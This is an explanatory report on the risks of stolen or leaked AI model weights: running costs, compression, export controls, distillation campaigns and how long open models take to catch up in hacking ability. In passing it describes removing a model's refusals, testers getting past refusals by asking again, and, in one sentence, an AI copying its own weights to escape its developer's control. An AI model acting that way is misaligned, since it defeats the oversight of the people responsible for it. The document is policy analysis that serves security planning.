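Some thieves would still want to publish the weights. An intruder took a closed image model from NovelAI, and it soon circulated as a torrent. An activist might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. Even a state might publish a frontier model if it lacked the computers to run it, or if it cared more about hurting the American company that owned it than about using it. The FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony, which was about to release a comedy about assassinating the country's leader.

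A theft can still do harm if the thief keeps the weights secret. If an American official is mainly worried about one foreign government, a secret theft by that government could be the worst outcome. But the model wouldn't spread to everyone who wanted it, as it would under the piracy analogy. The failure of takedown notices wouldn't matter either, since there would be nothing online to take down.

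### Could open-weight models reduce the demand for stolen ones?

Open-weight models could reduce demand for stolen weights, as streaming did for pirated songs. Someone who wants a private, cheap or uncensored model can already download one legally. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was close to the leading closed models on benchmarks, so many people would gain little from stolen weights.

Open-weight models are a less exact substitute for stolen weights than streaming is for pirated music, though. Spotify has the same recordings that people used to pirate, while an open-weight model is a different product from Claude and may be worse at some tasks. That might not matter to a small company that wants to summarise contracts, but it probably would to an intelligence service looking for undiscovered software flaws, because a small advantage could let it find flaws that others had missed. Open-weight models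 are therefore likely to reduce ordinary users' interest in stolen weights more than they reduce the threat from states.

Open-weight models can also make it less useful for a developer to protect its weights. If anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, keeping a closed model secret doesn't keep those abilities from anyone. This is the most persuasive reason to think, as Muffett does, that securing weights will become less important. But it depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up, which the history of file sharing can't show. They can catch up partly through distillation, which Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* distinguishes from piracy.

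The supply of free models may also be less reliable than the supply of free software. Thousands of people could improve Linux a little at a time on ordinary computers, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few organisations can afford to do it and give away the result. If companies like Moonshot AI stopped publishing their best models, hobbyists couldn't easily replace them. Existing copies would remain available but fall further behind newer models.

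### Where the comparison fits best

The analogy works best for open-weight models, because their developers let anyone download the file. The closest thing to copy protection in such a model is its training to refuse harmful requests. One skilled person can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone else to download. The search of Hugging Face described earlier found more than twice as many compressed copies of uncensored models as originals, which suggests that people pass them on.

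The analogy also fits models that companies install on phones and other devices. If a phone maker ships the same model on ten million phones, every phone must be able to decrypt the weights to run it. One owner who extracts them can share them with people who never bought the phone. The makers of DVD players faced much the same problem. Security chips can make extraction harder. A model that fits on a phone will usually be much less capable than a frontier model, but its small size makes it easy to share.

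A closed model becomes more like a pirated film as its developer gives copies to more customers and hosting companies. Similarly, Biddle and colleagues noticed that a satellite television broadcaster's potential losses grew with the number of customers who shared a decryption key. An AI developer can give each host a different key, which limits the damage from a stolen key. But anyone who gets a decrypted copy from any host has the whole model.

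Biddle and colleagues expected companies to pirate less than the public, because companies mostly try to obey the law and can police their own networks. That is a good reason to trust a cloud company more than an anonymous film buyer. But an employee may still leak a model, as happened when somebody at one of Mistral's early customers uploaded miqu.

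## How far does the cost of running a model limit who can use a stolen copy?

The cost of hardware would stop few determined people from running one copy of a stolen frontier model. Unlike a pirated film, which plays on any laptop, a large model needs a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but people can rent one for about $22 an hour. The cost matters much more to someone who wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of AI agents at once.

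### How many accelerators does one copy need?

To generate text at a useful speed, a computer has to read the model's weights from fast memory for every token. The usual way to do this is to load the whole model into the memory of several accelerators. The number needed is

**P × b / (8 × m), rounded up**

where P is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight and m is the memory of one accelerator in bytes. NVIDIA's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes. One trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fills seven H100s. At 8 bits each they take up 1,000 gigabytes and need thirteen.

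The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. These results take up more space as conversations get longer and more people use the model. Real files can also be bigger than the formula suggests, because developers often store some weights in more bits than others. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, takes up 610 gigabytes, according to *Kimi K2.6*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes software for running models. Eight H100s would hold it with only 30 gigabytes left for working memory.

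| Model | Weights | File size | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 56 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 610 GB | 8 |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 379 billion | 758 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| An imaginary closed model at 4 bits | 10 trillion | 5 TB | 63 |

K2-Horizon needs more accelerators than Kimi K2.6, despite having fewer weights, because it stores each weight in 16 bits. Newer accelerators have more memory. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so twelve of them would hold Kimi K3.

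In mid-October 2026, customers of specialist cloud companies paid an average of about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, a typical server with eight H100s costs $22 an hour, or $192,000 a year, and the three servers needed for Kimi K3 cost $66 an hour, or $576,000 a year. NVIDIA's newer B200 is faster and has more memory, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its rental price at $9.52 an hour in late November.

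The cost of buying a server is harder to estimate. *No Red Flags*, an analysis of the chip trade by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), uses Indonesian and Malaysian trade figures to calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server. That average includes some ordinary servers, so AI servers probably cost more. A server with eight H100s can also draw about 10 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply.

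### One copy or thousands of agents

A server can read a set of weights from memory once and use them to answer many requests at the same time. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports that B200s generate about 20 tokens a second for a single request, but more than 120 in total when they handle several. Software built for large services does much better. A big operator with a steady stream of requests therefore pays far less per token than someone running the model alone.

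It still needs a lot of accelerators. If each of A agents needs r tokens a second, and a server with eight accelerators produces q tokens a second in total, the number of accelerators is

**8 × A × r / q**

The table below is based on two invented numbers: each agent needs 20 tokens a second, and a server produces 2,000 tokens a second. If a server were five times as fast, the figures in the last two columns would fall by four-fifths. The chatbot is the one from the earlier smuggling example. It has 33 million customers, who each receive ten pages a day at about 700 tokens a page.

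| Use | Tokens per second | Accelerators | Yearly rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 2,000 | 8 | $190,000 |
| 10,000 agents | 200,000 | 800 | $19 million |
| 33 million chatbot customers | 2.7 million | 11,000 | $260 million |
| 1 million agents | 20 million | 80,000 | $1.9 billion |

The chatbot would need more accelerators than this at busy times. Even a company that owns its model can run out of computing power. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

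### How hobbyists lowered the barrier

The hobbyists who ran the leaked LLaMA at home in March 2023 relied on quantisation. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA model took up about 3.5 gigabytes and the largest about 33. Kimi K3 has 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA, so quantisation alone isn't enough to fit it on a laptop.

The newer trick relies on a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of Kimi K3 has 896 groups of weights, known as experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token, or less than 4 per cent. A computer can therefore leave most of the experts on its disk and load them as needed. In March 2026, according to Willison (2026), one hobbyist ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory, and another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at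 0.6 tokens a second.

A post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page describes a program called WASTE that does the same for Kimi K3. It generates about one token every three seconds on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. It has to fetch roughly 17 gigabytes of experts for each token and spends more than half its time reading them from disk.

| Machine running Kimi K3 | Tokens per second | Time for one page | Time for 10,000 tokens of reasoning |
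|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook with 64 GB of memory | 0.33 | 35 minutes | 8 hours |
| Home machine with 768 GB of memory and two gaming GPUs | 4 | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |
| B200 accelerators | 20 | 35 seconds | 8 minutes |

The last column matters because Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers. The middle row comes from one user's test, described in *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*, and a standard speed test crashed on the same machine. It also read only 50 to 70 tokens of input a second, so an agent would take about half an hour to read 100,000 tokens of code before it could start work.

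Squeezing the model into a smaller machine also makes it worse. Unsloth compared its compressed versions with the original:

| Version of Kimi K3 | File size | How often its top choice of token matches the original's | Typical probability it gives the correct next token | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 79% | 39% | 8 |
| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 90% | 58% | 11 |
| Original | 1,560 GB | 100% | 69% | 20 |

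The names are approximate because Unsloth stores the most important weights in more bits, so the "1-bit" file averages about 1.7 bits per weight. The probabilities are the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure that Unsloth reports as 2.58 for the smallest version and 1.46 for the original.

A model that matches the original on 79 per cent of tokens isn't necessarily wrong on the other 21 per cent, since several words will often do equally well. But an agent may generate tens of thousands of tokens in one task, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Someone who wanted a stolen model for long, difficult tasks would have good reason to pay to run the full version.

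Compression also takes skill. Unsloth tested someone else's 619-gigabyte version of Kimi K3, which was slightly larger than Unsloth's own smallest version, and found a perplexity of 54.56, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 2 per cent.

### What can a thief work out from the files?

The developers of WASTE and Unsloth's tools had a big advantage over a thief because Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3's architecture and the code for running it. Someone who stole only a closed model's weights would have to reconstruct both.

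Much of the information is in the weights file itself, which contains many tables of numbers, usually with names. A table with 150,000 rows and 8,000 columns probably belongs to a model with 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a width of 8,000. Counting the repeated groups of tables gives the number of layers. A layer with 896 similar sets of tables probably has 896 experts.

The file may not show how the model uses those tables. A thief may not know, for example, how many experts the model uses for each token, or which activation function (a simple formula) it applies to the numbers between multiplications. They could try the common options and see which lets the model predict ordinary text best.

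This works well if the thief can test each choice separately. Ten unknown choices with four options each would then require only 40 tests. If the model produces nonsense until every choice is right, there are more than a million combinations to try. A participant in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests that language models are "weirdly resilient" and might still work with the wrong activation function. That would help the thief, because a partly correct guess would give better results than a completely wrong one.

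Another participant estimates that rebuilding a model could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into its design. The upper figure assumes the thief would have to reinvent the developer's methods. The participant points out that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even though engineers had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

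A thief who can reach the weights can probably take some of the code too, because the machines that serve a model to customers need both. An intruder at a hosting company might find them together.

Even with the code, the thief needs engineers. WASTE supports only two designs for the part of a model that relates words to each other, and its developers say most other models would need new code. Unsloth had to fix bugs in existing software before it could run Kimi K3. But such work can be quick. By 5 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot unveiled the model, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* had compressed it enough to run on a single server with eight H200s.

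The thief would also need tools for running the model as an agent. A small team of good engineers could probably set all this up for a model with a conventional design, but a very unusual design could delay them for months.

### Could a thief make money by selling access?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't profit by offering a stolen model to the public. Banerjee's example is Russia, which has too few accelerators and too little scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief with an unreleased model might briefly sell something customers couldn't get elsewhere, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its best model and win them back.

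The argument depends on how far the developer is willing to cut its prices. Suppose it charges $100 for work that costs it $15, in line with the guess mentioned earlier that Anthropic's gross margin is 83 to 89 per cent. A thief whose costs were three times as high would spend $45 and could profit by charging $60. The developer could then cut its price to $40 and still earn $25, while the thief would lose money matching that price. But if the developer chose to keep its margin, the thief might be able to undercut it.

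A thief could also sell something the developer won't offer, such as the model with its refusals removed. That service would compete with uncensored open-weight models and wouldn't have to be as cheap as OpenAI's. But advertising it would be risky. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service to check whether it was running the stolen model.

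Banerjee lists several other reasons to steal weights. Someone might want to use the model for surveillance or weapons development without its safeguards, or publish it because they believe AI should be open. A thief might sell it to a government for more than $100 million, although Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a few months behind. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that can speed up AI research. A model could also copy its own weights to escape its developer's control, but it would then have to find accelerators to run on.

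None of these aims requires millions of customers, so high running costs don't rule them out.

### Hobbyists, criminals and companies

A hobbyist who downloaded a leaked frontier model could run it slowly at home or rent the hardware for an evening. Renting three servers with eight H100s each for four hours would cost about $340 at the advertised price. Someone who is curious or wants an answer to one dangerous question could afford that, but few hobbyists would pay it every day. Most would probably use a compressed copy or a smaller model.

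A criminal group could do much more. The crime syndicate in RAND's example has up to $1 million for an operation. The full amount would rent the three servers for a year and leave over $400,000. Under the assumptions above, even one server could run 100 agents looking for software flaws or writing to fraud victims, if the model fit on it. The group would have to hide its identity from the cloud company or use someone else's account. A stolen login to an AI service would be even cheaper, but the developer's safeguards would still apply.

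An established company can easily afford the hardware but has more reason to worry about lawsuits, and every engineer who works on the stolen model could become a witness. It might still secretly use the model to write software or produce training data for its own models. The temptation would be greatest for a company far behind its competitors and in a country where the model's developer would struggle to enforce a judgment.

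### What chip controls would change for a state

A government can afford to run a stolen model on a large scale, but it may not be able to get enough accelerators. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell them to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, according to Tolomia (2026).

Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A state with stolen weights could therefore have asked a company to upload them to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, then used them from home.

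BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will offer "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the US are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

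The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. On the assumptions above, a state could run about 9,500 agents without reaching the threshold. It might run more by using several unlinked data centres, since the rule counts their computing power separately.

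The high threshold fits the rule's purpose. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the stated aim of making it harder for companies in the restricted countries "to train advanced SI models" ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Training a frontier model takes many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, while running one copy of a finished model takes a few dozen at most. A rule aimed at training will therefore miss most small-scale uses of stolen weights.

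China also has many accelerators at home. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make that year. If that many were delivered, they could hold more than 80,000 full copies of Kimi K3.

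Smuggling adds to the supply. According to data from Nanos and colleagues, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other equipment, that would be 750,000 accelerators. About a tenth of them could run the million agents in the earlier table. Many are presumably in use for other work, but a government could take them over for something it considered urgent. Nanos and colleagues also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

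The November rule seems to be having an effect. The same analysis cites reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

Chip controls would have the most effect on a state that wanted to use stolen weights to catch up in AI research. The model could suggest thousands of experiments, but the state would need accelerators to run them, and running the model itself would leave fewer available. But a few hundred accelerators might be enough for hacking, surveillance or weapons research, and even a heavily sanctioned country could probably smuggle in that many.

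## What harm would a leak do, and for how long?

Film piracy mainly hurts the studio that made the film. A developer whose weights leak may also lose sales, but people can use the model to harm third parties too, such as patients at a hospital whose computers stop working after an attack. Open-weight models limit how much difference a leak makes, because anyone can eventually download one that is just as capable. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking ability. A few months can still matter a lot if defenders use the time well, or if a thief uses the model to get further ahead.

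### Why a few copies can do most of the harm

Suppose one pirated copy in five replaces a $10 sale. Each copy then costs the studio $2 on average, and a million copies cost it $2 million. If the studio could delete 99 per cent of the copies before anyone watched them, it would avoid nearly all of that loss.

Most copies of a leaked model that is good at hacking may do no harm, since most people who download it will want help with ordinary programming or just want to try it. But if three of a million copies belong to gangs that attack hospitals, those three could cause almost all the damage. Takedowns that reached 99 per cent of users would do little good, because the gangs have the most reason to keep a backup. Biological weapons are an even clearer case, since one successful attack could start an epidemic.

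### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest precedent is EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run programs on another machine over a network without a password. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to have written it and used it for years. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA.

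Four weeks after the leak, someone used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started with a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million.

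The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but two groups of attackers probably did most of the damage, and their victims had nothing to do with the NSA.

Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did, but many organisations still hadn't installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so it could spread to computers that had the fix.

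A leaked model would differ from EternalBlue in several ways, some making it less harmful and others more. EternalBlue was ready to use and ran on almost any computer, while a large model needs expensive hardware and someone to direct it, and its attacks may fail. But one update stopped EternalBlue on every machine that installed it. No update can stop a model's attacks in the same way, because after defenders fix one flaw the model can be used to look for another. A model can also help defenders find and fix flaws, which EternalBlue could not. The episode is good evidence that a leak can harm outsiders, but it's a poor guide to how much a leaked model would harm them or for how long.

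### The case that a leak matters little

If open-weight developers are about to publish an equally capable model, a leak only brings its abilities forward. A rough estimate of the harm it adds is

**added harm ≈ h × G**

where G is the number of months between the leak and the release of an equally capable open-weight model, and h is the extra harm that people do each month with the leaked model, compared with the models they already had. If open models take five months to catch up and the leaked model is already four months old, G is only one month.

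The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave open and closed models the same hacking tests, matched each open model with closed models that did about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the eight hardest would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second kind, known as a cyber range, requires a model to break into a simulated company network by itself. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take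 a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it.

The table adds a later result from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
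| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to its launch, 5 to its weights |

AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate of 4 to 7 months applies only to the best open model available, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by more than that on The Last Ones. AISI also considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

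The researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities.

Results were similar on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved its first that summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But Irregular found that the best closed models were still better at keeping a long attack going and recovering from setbacks.

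A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as models four to seven months behind can.

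The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A criminal who can wait a few months therefore has little reason to steal a closed model.

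### How distillation helps rivals catch up

Open-weight developers can close part of the gap through distillation, which means training their models on a closed model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year.

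American developers don't sell their best models in China. According to the advisory, the companies got around this by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a customer is. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens of output this way.

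Even ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 15.1 trillion used in the main training stage of K2-Horizon. The companies must therefore have trained capable models by other means before distillation could improve them. *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that the companies need to copy only the particular skills their models lack, and need fewer examples as their models improve.

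The agencies go much further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Some of the dates in their evidence conflict. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, which would explain part of the mismatch, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

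The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true, but Moonshot had little time to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and disabled it for almost three weeks because of the export order, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Any Fable 5 data must have gone into the last stages of training.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models were nevertheless among China's best, and concludes that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. The count could be misleading, though, because a few thousand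 well-chosen exchanges might teach a model more than a million routine ones. It also includes only the exchanges that Anthropic detected.

Distillation may not pass on every skill equally well. Kimi K3 was close to the leading closed models on general benchmarks but far behind them at hacking. According to The Decoder, this gap fits the accusation that Moonshot copied only some abilities. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within a few months. Moonshot says it gave that model far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier, 2026).

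According to Fox News, Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, distillation could expose third parties to some of the same risks as a leak.

Developers will find distillation hard to stop. The agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share warnings with one another, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. That last step could also give worse results to honest customers suspected by mistake. DSHR's Blog adds that a distiller could spread its requests over a network of hijacked devices. One such network that recently attacked a software site had five million devices, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to fewer than three per device on a network that size.

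### Is distillation theft?

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo in April 2026 about "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The same month, Mahmood told a congressional committee that distillation was one way China took American AI technology. OpenAI had earlier sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of "distillation attacks".

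Sokhansanj thinks "theft" is the wrong word. A distiller never gets the weights or the source code, and existing law gives developers few rights over what it does get:

- **Copyright** protects work by human authors, which an AI model's answers usually aren't.
- **Patents** cover particular inventions, and training on a model's answers doesn't in itself copy one.
- **Trade secret law** requires a secret, but anyone with an account can see the answers.

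The best counterargument is that someone with thousands of fake accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer would. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where the defendants used a program to collect insurance quotes from a public website. But that case also involved a private database and copied code.

Sokhansanj wrote in July that the claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. According to the September advisory, distillers did extract reasoning. This could just mean that they asked models to write out their steps, which would not reveal anything secret.

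The way distillers get access is more likely to be illegal. Breaking a company's terms of service is generally not a crime under the main US computer-crime law, especially since a 2021 Supreme Court decision. But a distiller who returns under a false name after the developer has cut off its access might be breaking that law.

American companies also distil each other's models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models.

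Sokhansanj is right that distillation isn't theft of a model, but how much a leak matters depends less on that legal label than on how quickly distillation can reproduce a dangerous ability.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. A leak shortens that time.

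For example, suppose defenders use a new model to search important software, and every two months they fix half of the serious flaws that remain. If the model leaks after one month, attackers can still use about 71 per cent of the flaws. If they instead have to wait seven months for an equally capable open model, only 9 per cent are left. The early leak therefore gives them about eight times as many flaws to use. The estimate h × G doesn't reflect this difference because it weights every month equally, although the first months are probably the most harmful.

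The benefit of delay is smaller if some organisations never install the fixes, as happened with EternalBlue. If a fifth of computers never get them, 77 per cent of openings remain after one month and 27 per cent after seven. Delay still helps, but only those who install the fixes.

Bengio and colleagues mention several ways to use the time. AI agents can already find unknown flaws, and Google says its Big Sleep agent helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. AI could also rewrite old, insecure programs in safer languages. Dividing a network into separate parts can keep an attack from spreading, and offline backups help an organisation recover. When Maersk was attacked in 2017, only one copy of a vital set of its network records survived, because a power cut in Ghana happened to have disconnected it.

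But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related threats. Attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find flaws, and they need only one flaw.

### Models that open developers can't yet match

AISI measures the gap between closed and open models from the day a closed model is released, but the developer has the weights before then. If the developer tests a model for three months before release and open models catch up five months after release, someone who steals the weights on the day training ends has an eight-month lead over open models. Before release, rivals can't distill the model to catch up sooner, because they can't query it.

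Developers may also hold back their strongest models for longer, or release them to only a few customers. AISI notes that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it.

A stolen model that speeds up AI research could give its holder a lead that lasts after open models catch up with that model. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Dario Amodei that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors.

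Imagine a state laboratory and an open-weight developer that are both six months behind the frontier. The laboratory steals a frontier model, which makes its research 50 per cent faster. After six months the open-weight developer publishes a model as good as the stolen one. By then the laboratory has done nine months' worth of research. If it learned nothing from the weights about how to build a better model, it is three months ahead of the open-weight developer, but if it could build directly on the stolen model, it is nine months ahead. Its lead could keep growing if each new model made the next one easier to develop.

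The 50 per cent figure is invented, and the real gain would depend on whether the laboratory had enough accelerators to run both the model and its experiments. The example also assumes that nobody else had a copy. If the weights leaked publicly, the open-weight developer might speed up too.

### What if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April 2026?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. AISI ranked its improvement, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month, among the largest it had seen. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

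Open models fell far short of this at first. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached only step 11 of The Last Ones on average. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts.

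AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any program the attacker chose, but Kimi K3 didn't succeed with any.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In December AISI reported that the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, at hacking. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a small simulated company network, while Mythos 5 succeeded in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest test, although two newer OpenAI models had.

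With so few attempts, the true success rates could differ a lot. AISI also compared Kimi with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, open models took about seven months to catch up.

A leak in April would therefore have given criminals and foreign governments about seven months with a hacking tool that nobody could legally download. The organisations in Project Glasswing had only just started using it to look for flaws, so they would have lost most of their head start. Smaller organisations outside the programme would have been even less ready.

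The leak would have changed less for the most capable states, which already have skilled hackers and would have gained mainly in speed and scale, than for other attackers. Other attackers could already try to misuse GPT-5.5, and by July four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones. But those models came with filters, and their developers could spot suspicious customers and close their accounts. A leaked Mythos Preview would have had neither restriction once someone removed its refusals.

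A leak of the same file in December 2026 would add much less harm, at least for hacking, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those eight months are a good reason to protect weights even if the protection won't last forever. They also suggest that developers should spend less effort guarding old models than new ones.

### Which benefits would an illicit copy bring?

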